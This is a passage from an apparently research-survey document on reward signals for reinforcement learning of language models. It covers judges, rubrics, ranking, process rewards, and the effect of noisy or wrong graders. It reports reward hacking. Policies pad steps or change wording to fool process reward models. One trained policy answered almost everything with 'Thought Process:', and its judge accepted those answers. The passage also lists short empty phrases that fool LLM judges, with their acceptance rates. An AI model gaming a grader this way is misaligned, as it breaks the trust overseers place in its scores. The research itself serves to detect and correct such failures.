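A judge that fails to distinguish between responses may do better if it can return more than two values. Zhang and colleagues compared true/false verdicts on each criterion of a rubric with ratings from 0 to 10. They trained two small policies with each of two judges, tested them on four sets of medical and scientific questions, and used a stronger model for the final grading. The 0-to-10 ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight training setups and the uniformity rate in seven.

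The policies improved less reliably. Ratings led to a higher average test score in 10 of 16 comparisons, and a fair coin gives at least 10 heads in 16 tosses about 23% of the time. The results depended heavily on the judge. Ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, but in only three of eight with the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

More accurate judgments do not always train better policies. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy against the majority verdict of three stronger models. When GPT-OSS-20B gave ratings on a finer scale, its accuracy fell in all four setups, yet the policies it trained usually improved. The smaller judge became more accurate in three of four setups, but most of its policies did not improve. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar case, in which a checklist judge was less accurate than specialized reward models on a standard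 benchmark but trained better policies.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that ratings help because they separate more responses and are more stable. That can't be the whole explanation, since ties fell with the weaker judge too. They also varied the order in which the judge writes. A verdict followed by a critique gave the best policy in 12 of 16 comparisons, ahead of a critique followed by a verdict and of a verdict alone, but it didn't consistently reduce ties. A judge writes from left to right, so a later critique can't affect the verdict, and any advantage over a verdict alone must come from the different prompt or from chance.

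The main objection to finer scores is that they may add only noise. Given eight equally good responses, a true/false judge accepts them all, and the policy rightly learns nothing. A judge that rates them might give seven of them 0.7 and one 0.8. GRPO turns these scores into advantages of −0.38 and +2.65, the same values it would produce if one response were correct and seven were wrong. If the extra 0.1 is random, its effect will tend to cancel over many groups, and the main harm will be wasted computation. If the judge gives it for a longer answer or a more confident tone, the policy will learn to write that way.

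Having a judge score the same responses repeatedly tests whether the differences between their scores are random. Zhang and colleagues had each judge score the responses five times, and ratings were more consistent than true/false verdicts in seven of eight setups. So the differences weren't just noise, but a judge that consistently favored long answers would also pass this test.

When Han and colleagues added their reasoning score to the test result without multiplying it by the uplift, performance was 51.6%, slightly below the 52.3% from test results alone. The difference is too small to show that the score did harm, but the extra detail didn't help. A policy can write coherent reasoning that omits the one constraint the code has to respect. Multiplying by the uplift stops such reasoning from earning extra credit. Policies trained with that change beat those trained on tests alone for all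 three model families, by 2.0 to 2.6 percentage points on code, but the method requires several extra runs of the second model for each response.

#### Partial credit from rubrics

A rubric can also spread out the scores, because a response that meets 17 of 18 criteria earns more than one that meets 12. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues, 2026) designed rewards to make use of this spread. It dropped questions with fewer than four criteria, which tended to produce trivial rewards, and in one version added a bonus that grew with the logarithm of the rubric's length.

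On 500 held-out questions about the heart, the policy trained with this bonus reached an accuracy of 0.502, up from 0.362 for the base model. Policies trained with the two rewards from Gunjal and colleagues reached 0.396 with the weighted sum and 0.412 with the single rating. The gap is much larger than the choice of test questions could explain, but this comparison doesn't account for variation between training runs.

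The reason for the gap is less clear. Partial credit alone can't explain it, because the weighted sum gives partial credit too. Ahmadi and colleagues argue that the bonus strengthens learning on questions with long rubrics. But all six responses in a group answer the same question and share its rubric, and GRPO cancels any factor that multiplies all their rewards equally. The bonus can help only if it widens some reward differences within a group more than others.

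### Ranking responses against each other

A judge that can't assign reliable scores may still identify the better of two responses. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a direct reward model and a generative one on the same preferences. The generative model was much better at comparing responses, but most of this advantage disappeared when they used the model as a reward.

They blame the usual way of extracting a score, which is to show the model a response beside a reference and take the probability that it will name the response as better. If the model reasons first, the reasoning has usually settled the verdict before the model writes it. The probability is then near 0 or 1, which makes it a poor measure of how much better the response is.

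Wang and colleagues discard the probability and count wins. The model compares the responses in a group with one another, and the reward is

$$r(x, y_i) = \alpha \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}[y_i \succ y_j]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[y_i \succ y_j]$ is 1 if the model prefers $y_i$ to $y_j$, and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. If the model's preferences are consistent, eight responses get 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 0 wins, with no ties at all. Preferences aren't always consistent, since a model may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The team therefore repeats each comparison and takes a majority vote, then looks for the ranking that overrules as few votes as possible.

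Compared with the probability-based reward, this raised the policy's score from 35.8% to 41.3% on AlpacaEval2 and from 8.0% to 11.2% on ArenaHardV2, two tests of open-ended chat. It also raised the score on MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice exam, from 52.9% to 57.3%. The exam result is more reassuring because the exam is graded against an answer key, so the policy can't raise its score by writing in a style that judges score highly.

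Ranking always produces a winner, even when no response is good. The top-ranked of eight responses gets an advantage of +1.53 whether all eight are equally bad or it is the only good one. In the second case, the runner-up still gets +1.09 despite being poor. A narrow win also counts the same as an overwhelming one, although Wang and colleagues argue that win counts reflect the size of the difference in quality.

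Comparisons also require many more judge calls, so the team offers a version that reduces them by comparing each response with a few fixed "anchor" responses. This can bring the ties back. If the score is the number of anchors a response beats, three anchors allow only four scores, so a group of eight responses must contain ties.

### Credit for steps and words

None of these methods helps the policy identify which paragraph of a long report is wrong. That requires scoring parts of the response separately. A process reward model scores each reasoning step, so a mistake in step four can lower the advantage of that step without affecting the first three. To train one, the developer needs labels for individual steps, which are easiest to produce in subjects such as mathematics, where each step is right or wrong.

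The more serious objection is that policies learn to exploit these models, partly because of how the step scores are combined. If the reward is their sum, and each sound step earns 0.9, a policy can double its reward from 4.5 to 9 by spreading the same argument over ten steps instead of five. Averaging the scores removes this incentive, but a policy can then offset one bad step by adding many trivial good ones.

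Gupta and Joshi collect evidence that hacking happens in practice. In one experiment, a policy lost 43% of the reward it had gained from training against a process reward model when its responses were rephrased, which suggests that the reward model was rewarding wording as well as logic. In another, by Agrawal and others, a process reward model graded whole responses, and a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 71.11% to 31.16%. Before training, one of the hacked reward models had resisted attacks designed to fool it, so a model that passes such a test can still be hacked.

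Agrawal's remedy was to use the process reward model's step scores only when every attempt in a group had failed, a case in which GRPO would otherwise learn nothing. When the answer key can separate the responses, it still determines the reward. This avoided the reward hacking seen before, but it requires an answer key, which open-ended tasks lack.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, try to get credit for individual tokens out of an ordinary judge, without any step labels. The judge reads the response and decides whether it meets a criterion. The method then calculates how sensitive that verdict is to each token. In symbols, if $e_t$ is the list of numbers that represents token $t$ inside the judge, and $z$ is the verdict, the token's contribution is

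$$b_t = e_t^{\top}\, \nabla_{e_t} \log p_{\text{judge}}(z \mid x, y, c)$$

where $c$ is the criterion. A softmax turns these contributions into shares that add up to 1, and each token receives its share of the reward. All of this takes one backward pass through the judge, the same kind of calculation that training uses to find gradients.

A token's advantage depends on the reward from that point onward. Suppose a response earns a reward of 1, divided among its four sentences as 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1. The reward still to come is 1.0 at the start of the first sentence, 0.9 at the second, 0.7 at the third and 0.1 at the last. GRPO compares these values with the average over all tokens in the group.

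The judge in these experiments was a frozen copy of the starting policy, so the gains couldn't come from a stronger model's knowledge. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the method scored 68.9 on ResearchQA, a set of academic questions, compared with 65.9 for ordinary GRPO and 67.0 for RuscaRL, which also gives one reward per response. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method beat RuscaRL by 3.8 points on HealthBench and 1.1 on ResearchQA.

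The method can only divide up credit that the judge has already given. A response that fails a criterion gets no credit for it, so the method can't show where the response went wrong. If all eight responses pass, their tokens still get different advantages, but largely because less reward remains toward the end of any response. These differences don't help identify which response is better. The calculation also requires access to the judge's parameters, so it won't work with a judge behind a typical API.

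The gradient identifies the words that influenced the judge's verdict, which may not be the words that made the response good. If a judge accepts a wrong answer because it opens with a confident sentence, that sentence will probably get much of the credit. An ordinary reward would spread the credit over the whole response, so the policy could learn to exploit the judge faster from the gradient.

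## Random errors and how much training tolerates

Suppose a judge accepts 20% of bad responses and rejects 10% of good ones, and its errors are random. A good response then earns an average reward of 0.9 and a bad one 0.2. Good responses still pay better, but by 0.7 instead of 1. In general, with FNR for the false-negative rate and FPR for the false-positive rate, the gap is

$$J = \mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{good}] - \mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{bad}] = (1 - \mathrm{FNR}) - \mathrm{FPR}$$

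Statisticians call J Youden's index. A perfect grader has a J of 1. A grader that tosses a coin has a J of 0, and so does one that accepts everything, because both accept good and bad responses at the same rate. A grader with a negative J accepts bad responses more often than good ones.

Training can arguably tolerate random errors. The policy can't learn to trigger them, so they tend to cancel out over thousands of groups, and good responses still receive higher rewards on average.

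GRPO complicates the picture slightly. Subtracting the group mean removes the 0.2 that even bad responses earn on average, but the formula then divides by the standard deviation, which the errors also change. In a large group, the average advantage of good responses exceeds that of bad ones by

$$\frac{J}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}, \qquad q = \mathrm{FPR} + J s$$

where $s$ is the share of responses that are good and $q$ the share that the grader accepts. If half the responses are good, the gap is 2 with a perfect grader and 1.41 with the judge above, so about 70% of the signal survives. If only 2% are good, the gap falls from 7.14 to 1.71, and only 24% survives.

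A perfect grader accepts so few responses to a hard question that the standard deviation of the rewards is small, and dividing by it magnifies each success. With a 20% false positive rate, more than nine in ten accepted responses are wrong, and the standard deviation rises from 0.14 to 0.41. The same J therefore does much more damage on hard questions than on medium ones.

### Slower learning or a worse policy

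Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask whether random errors only slow training down or also change where it ends. In the simplest version of their model, each response is either good or bad, and the share of good responses changes at the rate

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,s^2(1-s)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. Above 0, accuracy climbs toward 100%, however noisy the grader. At 0 it drifts, and below 0 it falls toward zero. On this account a lower J only makes the trip longer, and Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps.

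The model assumes small updates on fresh responses from the current policy, random errors, and no KL penalty. The equation describes the average over unlimited samples, so it ignores sampling noise. The policy must also get the question right some of the time initially, because at $s = 0$ the right-hand side is zero and learning never starts.

To test the prediction, the team trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They checked its responses with unit tests and flipped the verdicts at random at chosen rates. Each run lasted 1,410 steps with eight responses per problem, and the results are averages over five runs. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

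| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of learning matches the prediction in every row, but the claim that only the speed changes is much less secure. With the error rates from the opening example, the policy gained 5.8 points, compared with 8.0 with clean verdicts, and training stopped before it was clear whether it would catch up. Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about the long run. The collapse in the last row is also surprisingly severe for a J barely below 0. The training software gave zero to responses that ran past the length limit, which may have pushed J lower and caused part of the collapse.

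The two rows at 0.3 show that J alone doesn't determine the result, since false positives do more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues link this to their formula for the late stage of training, but that formula predicts the opposite. In it, the remaining errors shrink as the inverse square of time when there are no false negatives, but only as the inverse of time when there are some, so the run with false positives should finish faster.

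The expression J/σ offers a better explanation. At a success rate of 12.8%, the gap between good and bad responses is 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. When most responses are wrong, there are many chances to accept a bad one by mistake, and all those mistaken acceptances add noise. The order reverses once the policy is right most of the time. False positives are therefore the costlier error for a policy that is still mostly failing, as this one was throughout. (The calculation treats every problem as equally hard, which they surely weren't.)

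#### What a KL penalty changes

A KL penalty weakens the case that only speed is at stake, because it pulls the policy back toward its starting point while the reward pulls it forward. A weaker reward signal loses some of that contest permanently. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that, with the penalty, random errors lower the final accuracy however long training runs, although the policy still ends up better than it began if J is positive. In their model, training settles at an accuracy $s^*$ that satisfies

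$$\log\frac{s^*}{1-s^*} = \log\frac{s_0}{1-s_0} + \frac{J}{\beta\,\sigma(s^*)}$$

where $s_0$ is the starting accuracy, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and a small constant in the original is left out.

The loss in the proof can be large or negligible, depending on the penalty. For a policy that starts at 20% accuracy, with a very strong penalty of $\beta = 1$, the formula gives a final accuracy of about 68% with a perfect grader and 51% with the judge from the opening example. At $\beta = 0.1$, both figures exceed 99.99%. The formula assumes that every iteration finds the exact best policy, which real training doesn't do, so these numbers mainly show how sensitive the loss is to the penalty.

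### Experiments that flip the rewards

In some experiments, training tolerates far more error than one would expect from J. Gupta and Joshi report one from *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025), in which Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with proximal policy optimization. They reversed the reward for 40% of the questions, so that wrong answers earned more than right ones. This cut J to 0.2, and the average signal to a fifth. Yet the policy's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 4.82% to 72.02%. With no rewards reversed, it reached 75.85%, so the policy still made about 95% of the gain. When the reward was reversed for half the questions, making J 0, the policy failed to learn.

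These flips reverse the treatment of every response to an affected question, so they aren't strictly random, and that may make them easier to tolerate. Gupta and Joshi also describe *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough* (2026), in which Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye trained code-writing policies and compared two ways of flipping verdicts. When they reversed all the verdicts in up to 15% of groups, the best validation reward stayed within 2 points of the clean run. When they flipped 10% of responses individually, it fell by 3.0 to 4.7 points, even though J was higher (0.8 against 0.7).

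GRPO's normalization could account for this. Reversing a whole group changes the sign of its advantages but not the standard deviation of its rewards. If all eight responses in a group are wrong, their rewards remain equal after the reversal, and the group still produces no update. When verdicts are flipped individually at a 10% rate, the grader has a 57% chance of accepting at least one of the eight wrong responses, and the resulting update is noise. On a question with a 2% success rate, the expected difference in advantage between correct and incorrect responses falls to 70% of its original size when 15% of groups are reversed, and to 35% when 10% of individual verdicts are flipped.

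#### Experiments with large losses

El Mansouri's team found much larger losses from random flips. Gupta and Joshi put them at between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model. The setup made recovery harder. It fixed the number of passes through the data, so slower learning meant a lower final score. It also applied a KL penalty and left out GRPO's clipping rule, which limits how far one batch of rewards can move the policy. When the team restored clipping in a short test, accuracy with noisy rewards rose by about 6 points, so the training setup probably caused part of the loss.

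How much random error training tolerates also depends on the policy. In experiments by Lv and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model about the same size as the Qwen one, collapsed when 30% of questions had flipped rewards. J was 0.4, so training should only have slowed down.

One possible reason is that the model assumes unlimited samples. A real run samples only a few responses per question, and a series of unlucky samples can lower accuracy. Recovery is then slow because the factor $s^2(1-s)^2$ is about 160 times smaller at a success rate of 2% than at 50%. A policy that starts with fewer correct answers can tolerate fewer unlucky samples. The published comparison doesn't isolate this cause, but in practice a noise level that one policy tolerates may ruin the training of another.

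### Cheap judges

Flipped verdicts are convenient for experiments, but a developer choosing a judge wants to know how much its actual mistakes will harm training. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, used more than 11,000 GPU-hours to study this. They screened 52 models as judges and chose 12 to train Qwen3 policies with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Every task had a rubric and came from either HealthBench or PRBench, a set of professional problems in law and finance.

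The team used three expensive models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) as references, both to check the cheaper judges and to score the trained policies. It measured each judge's agreement with the references on a fixed set of responses using an F1 score, which is 1 when the judge accepts exactly the responses the reference accepts.

Judges that agreed more with the references often did not produce better policies. On the full HealthBench evaluation, the 8B policy scored 0.46 when trained with Grok 4.20 as the judge and 0.37 when trained with GPT-OSS-20B, although GPT-OSS-20B agreed more with the references. The policy trained with Gemma 4 26B, a Google model small enough to run locally, scored 0.45.

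On a sample of HealthBench tasks, grading with Claude Opus 4.6 cost $133.20 per 1,000 tasks, and grading with Gemma 4 26B cost $0.45. Most of the difference came from the price per token, but Opus also used 3.9 times as many tokens, partly because it checked one criterion per call. Averaged over all the tasks and references, policies trained with Gemma 4 26B scored 1 point below those trained with the best judge and achieved 95% of the available improvement.

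The team picked Gemma 4 26B after seeing these results, so the results are biased in its favor. A simpler rule, taking the cheapest judge with at least 80% accuracy against the references, gave an average gap of 2.7 points and captured 82% of the improvement. But on the full HealthBench evaluation, the gap was 6.2 points and the policy captured only 46%.

It would be a mistake to read this as proof that training tolerates errors in general. Plesner and colleagues didn't train any policy with the reference judges because of the cost, so the comparison can't show what a nearly perfect grader would have achieved. The same references measured agreement and scored the policies, and they may share biases with the judges used in training. (Two human experts found no mistakes in 50 of Opus's verdicts, which is reassuring but a small check.)

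Agreement can also predict training poorly for a harmless reason. If a judge is too lenient about the same criterion in all eight responses, its agreement falls, but the shared error cancels in GRPO and does not harm the policy.

LFM2 24B had an F1 of 0.54 on the hard HealthBench tasks, and a 1.7B policy trained with it ended well below where it had started. Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 26B had nearly the same F1 as judges, about 0.76, but Gemma produced one of the best policies and Qwen one of the worst. Policies trained with Qwen also ended below their starting point. If the two judges' errors had been random, similar error rates should have led to similar results. Which responses they misjudged must therefore have mattered, though Plesner and colleagues don't identify what made the difference.

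Other results with real judges are consistent with this. According to Gupta and Joshi, one study found that judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a policy worse than before training, while those with 92% or more improved it. If a judge with 81% accuracy had made random errors equally often in both directions, its J would have been 0.62, and the policy should have improved.

### Correcting the rewards

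If a developer knows the error rates, it seems possible to undo their effect. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, give two ways to try. The backward correction replaces the observed reward $r$ with

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - \mathrm{FPR}}{1 - \mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FNR}}$$

For the judge with a 20% false-positive rate and a 10% false-negative rate, an accepted response now earns (1 − 0.2)/0.7 = 1.143, and a rejected one earns (0 − 0.2)/0.7 = −0.286. The judge accepts a good response 90% of the time, so its average reward is

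$$0.9 \times 1.143 + 0.1 \times (-0.286) = 1$$

and the average for a bad response is

$$0.2 \times 1.143 + 0.8 \times (-0.286) = 0$$

These averages equal the true rewards, so the correction is unbiased. Individual rewards are still wrong, and they are now further apart. At a J of 0.2, the two possible rewards would be 5 apart, and each mistake would move the policy correspondingly more.

The forward correction avoids the division and needs only the false-negative rate (FNR). It multiplies the update for an accepted response by FNR (0.1 in the example) and the update for a rejected one by FNR − 1 (−0.9). The average multiplier is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0 for good responses and 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = −0.7, or −J, for bad ones. On average, the policy therefore learns only by moving away from bad responses, which shifts probability to good ones.

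Both corrections have to come after GRPO's group normalization or replace it, because normalization would otherwise cancel them. Suppose the judge accepts half of a group. The corrected rewards of 1.143 and −0.286 have a mean of 0.429 and a standard deviation of 0.714, so normalization turns them into +1 and −1, the same advantages that uncorrected rewards of 1 and 0 would have produced. Cai and colleagues therefore feed the corrected values directly into the update and divide them, if at all, by a fixed or slowly changing number.

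#### Estimating the rates

Developers rarely know the error rates and have to estimate them during training. Cai and colleagues use a rule to check mathematical answers and send a random sample of its rejections to a small judge with 1.5 billion parameters. Suppose the rule accepts 600 responses and rejects 400, and the judge overturns eight of 40 sampled rejections. That suggests 80 of the 400 rejections are false negatives. If every accepted response was correct, the rule rejected 80 of the 680 correct responses, a false-negative rate of about 12%.

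The forward correction worked well even when the estimated rates were somewhat off. The backward correction also worked well when the team underestimated the rates, but it performed worse when they overestimated them, because the denominator became too small.

The team then tried the estimated correction with real graders on four policies. They measured accuracy as the average over six mathematics tests, with 16 attempts at each problem and five training seeds.

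| Policy | Before training | Rule | LLM judge | Rule with appeals | Rule with forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

In "Appeals", the small judge rechecked answers the rule had rejected, and its verdicts changed the rewards directly. This did worse than the rule alone for three of the four policies, perhaps because the judge also accepted wrong answers that the rule had rejected. Using the judge's verdicts only to estimate the false-negative rate worked better, gaining 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rule.

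El Mansouri and colleagues used reward models as graders, estimated how often each one flipped a verdict, and adjusted the updates in a similar way. They report that this correction improved results by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in code.

#### What the corrections correct

It is less clear that removing noise explains these gains. With random errors and no normalization, uncorrected rewards already move the policy in the right direction on average, but their effect is scaled by J. If the error rates are the same for every question, the backward correction undoes this scaling, and a developer could do much the same by raising the learning rate and weakening the KL penalty to match.

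The forward correction amounts to subtracting 0.9 from every reward in the example. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the average direction of the update, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge, but it can matter in a small batch or once clipping starts. Both methods also drop the division by each group's standard deviation, so a comparison with ordinary GRPO can't separate the effect of the correction from the effect of that change.

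Another reason for doubt is that El Mansouri and colleagues found that, with artificial noise, their corrected method sometimes did better than training on clean rewards, for example with Llama-3.2-1B. A method that only removed noise would not be expected to do this. They suggest that the correction may have a regularizing effect.

Still, the corrected versions may be safer when errors aren't random. Cai and colleagues simulated a grader that rejected 5% of correct answers in standard formats and 45% of those in unusual formats, and accepted 20% of wrong answers in both. J was positive for both formats, but training with ordinary GRPO lowered average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%. Accuracy rose to 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. The damage from uncorrected errors can also spread beyond the training task. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.2-3B's score on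 ARC-C, a multiple-choice science test, fell from 73.9 to 43.9 in the same project.

### Wrong answer keys that match the policy's mistakes

The corrections fail when a wrong answer key matches the policy's own mistakes. The misprinted key, for example, lists 1/4 as the answer to 3/4 − 1/4. If the policy often makes that error, training makes it more common. If the key listed 97, which the policy never gives, the grader would reject all eight responses and the problem would not change the policy.

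No correction based on overall error rates can fix this. The backward correction subtracts a constant from every reward and divides the result by another constant. If the divisor is positive, the wrong response still earns more than the right one. Cai and colleagues show that an extra bias remains whenever errors depend on something in the response besides its correctness.

Zhu and Kang tested this kind of error in *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which Gupta and Joshi summarize. They replaced correct keys with wrong answers that the model had produced. Accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The forward correction failed even with the true error rates, and the only remedy that worked was rechecking the keys. The trained policies were also less likely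 than the untrained model to solve a problem at least once in several attempts.

The 9.8-point loss looks oddly small for a run in which every key was supposed to be wrong. One reason is that 16.4% of the "wrong" answers were actually correct, because the original keys were incomplete or the program comparing answers had missed a match. Another possible reason is that some of the improvement in these experiments doesn't depend on the rewards being right.

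### When random rewards raise scores

Shao and colleagues demonstrated this possibility in *Spurious Rewards* (2026). According to Gupta and Joshi, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which carry no information about correctness, raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Under the J analysis, the model should have learned nothing from random rewards.

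The effect was much weaker elsewhere. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and most of the Qwen gain disappeared on the 2025 AIME problems. Researchers disagree about the cause. GRPO's clipping rule may reinforce habits the model already has, such as reasoning in code. Other researchers calculate that this effect is too small and attribute the gains to the strength of the model. The model may also have seen the test problems during training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

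This is a reason to be careful with claims that training tolerates bad rewards, especially when they rest on a Qwen model and an old mathematics benchmark, as the result with 40% of questions flipped does. If random rewards can produce most of the improvement, a policy that does nearly as well with noisy rewards as with clean ones may have learned little from either. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 of the 46 studies that train a policy use a Qwen model. Gupta and Joshi recommend adding a run with random rewards, using more than one family of models, and testing on problems published after the model's training data was collected.

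## How often graders accept bad answers

In most of those experiments, researchers chose the error rates. Real graders' error rates vary widely, and different kinds of grader tend to err in opposite directions. Gupta and Joshi cite two measurements on MATH-500 by Cai and colleagues. A rule that compared final answers rejected 10.4% of correct responses and accepted no wrong ones. An LLM judge rejected 16.2% of correct responses and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. J was therefore about 0.90 for the rule and about 0.50 for the judge.

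### Rules that reject and judges that accept

Rule-based graders often reject correct answers written in unexpected forms. According to Gupta and Joshi, Huang and colleagues found that at least 99% of the mathematical answers these graders accepted were correct, but the graders accepted only 86% to 93% of the correct answers. On general science questions, where answers come in more forms, the graders accepted 35% to 58% of the correct answers.

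Xu and colleagues examined 226,000 responses that a rule had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. This differs from the false-negative rate, which is the share of correct responses that the rule rejected. If the policy was right 70% of the time, a false-negative rate of about 27% would be enough to produce the 38.5% figure.

How often a checker makes mistakes depends largely on how the developer configures it. In an audit by Xin, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of answers, all mathematically equivalent to the key. One checker also accepted wrong answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more, probably because it allowed an error of one part in 10,000.

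Unit tests for code err more toward accepting wrong code, because they try only some of the possible inputs. Stricter tests can instead reject correct code. When a language model wrote tests to cover the missed inputs, 61.9% of them rejected the known correct solution.

LLM judges mostly err by accepting wrong answers, but a reward model can err more by rejecting correct ones. El Mansouri and colleagues used AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, as a grader. Gupta and Joshi report its false-positive rate as 2.0% and its false-negative rate as 39.2%. Its J (1 minus the sum of the two error rates) is about 0.59, a little higher than that of the LLM judge on MATH-500, but it rejects more than twice the share of correct answers that the judge does.

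Those two rates depend on the cutoff as well as the model. The team accepted every answer that AceMath-7B-RM scored above a threshold, and a lower threshold would have accepted more good answers and more bad ones. The team estimated the rates on a small calibration set whose wrong answers were deliberately corrupted versions of solutions. Such answers may be easier to catch than the mistakes a policy makes on its own, so the true false-positive rate in training could be higher.

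Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a grader's errors depends more on what it checks and who built it than on whether it is a rule or a model. Their conclusion fits the exceptions, but a developer who replaces a rule with a judge will usually get fewer false negatives and more false positives.

### How many accepted answers are wrong

A false-positive rate of 10% sounds tolerable, but its effect depends on how often the policy is right. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. If the policy gets 10 of 100 attempts right, the grader accepts nine of those and nine of the 90 wrong attempts, so half of the accepted answers are wrong. If the policy gets 70 right, the grader accepts 63 good answers and three bad ones, and under 5% of the accepted answers are wrong. In general, if $s$ is the share of responses that are good,

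$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{\mathrm{FPR}\,(1-s)}{\mathrm{FPR}\,(1-s) + (1-\mathrm{FNR})\,s}$$

The same formula gives the following results for the measured rates above.

| Grader | Accepted answers that are wrong, policy right 10% of the time | Policy right 30% of the time | Policy right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example (10% FPR, 10% FNR) | 50% | 21% | 5% |
| LLM judge on MATH-500 (33.6%, 16.2%) | 78% | 48% | 15% |
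| AceMath-7B-RM (2.0%, 39.2%) | 23% | 7% | 1% |

The example grader has a J of 0.8 in all three columns, so training can still succeed if its errors are random. But the wrong answers it accepts may share a feature, such as a phrase or a format, which training would then reinforce.

The values in each row of the table also fall from left to right, which suggests that the problem shrinks as the policy improves. This holds only if the grader's error rates stay the same while the policy changes.

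### Empty responses that judges accept

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run with Qwen2.5-7B as the policy and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model about ten times as large, as the judge. For each of 30,000 questions, the judge received the question, the policy's response and a reference answer, and output yes or no. The team used REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than GRPO, with four responses per question and a small KL penalty.

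During the run, responses shrank sharply to under 30 tokens, and the policy moved far from its starting point despite the penalty. The team then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions, and it answered 94.26% of them with only the words "Thought Process:". Another 3.00% of its responses were "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and most of the rest were variations on that sentence. The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct.

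Zhao and colleagues tested ten responses that contain no answer to see whether other judges had the same fault. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The others were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They submitted each one as the answer to every question in five test sets, about 18,000 questions. None of the ten can be correct, so every acceptance is a false positive.

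| Judge | GSM8K (school mathematics) | AIME (competition mathematics) | Average over five test sets | Highest rate for one response on one set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 83.4% | 89.1% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6% | 54.0% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 21.5% | 3.6% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 4.7% | 28.2% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 17.6% | 0.4% | 6.0% | 37.3% |

The commercial models did much better than the open ones, but none was reliable on every test set. OpenAI's o1 almost never accepted an empty response to an AIME problem, yet it accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." for 37.3% of the school problems. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet did well on the school problems but accepted a blank space for 57.7% of the harder problems in the MATH set.

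These rates don't measure how often the judges accept ordinary wrong answers. A policy may never submit a lone colon, and the same judges do well on normal responses. Qwen2.5-72B scored 94.3% on VerifyBench, a public test of answer checking. On 500 responses, its Cohen's kappa with human graders was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for GPT-4o. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.) A developer who checked only accuracy would have had little reason to reject Qwen2.5-72B as a judge.

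Other responses work too, so blocking these ten wouldn't solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues searched about 1.5 million short texts for ones similar in meaning to three of the English openers. GPT-4o accepted "Let's do this step by step." for 50.0% of the school problems. But small changes can greatly affect the acceptance rate. GPT-4o accepted "Solution:" for 36.6% of the school problems but "The solution" for only 7.6%.

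#### Larger judges, written reasoning and votes

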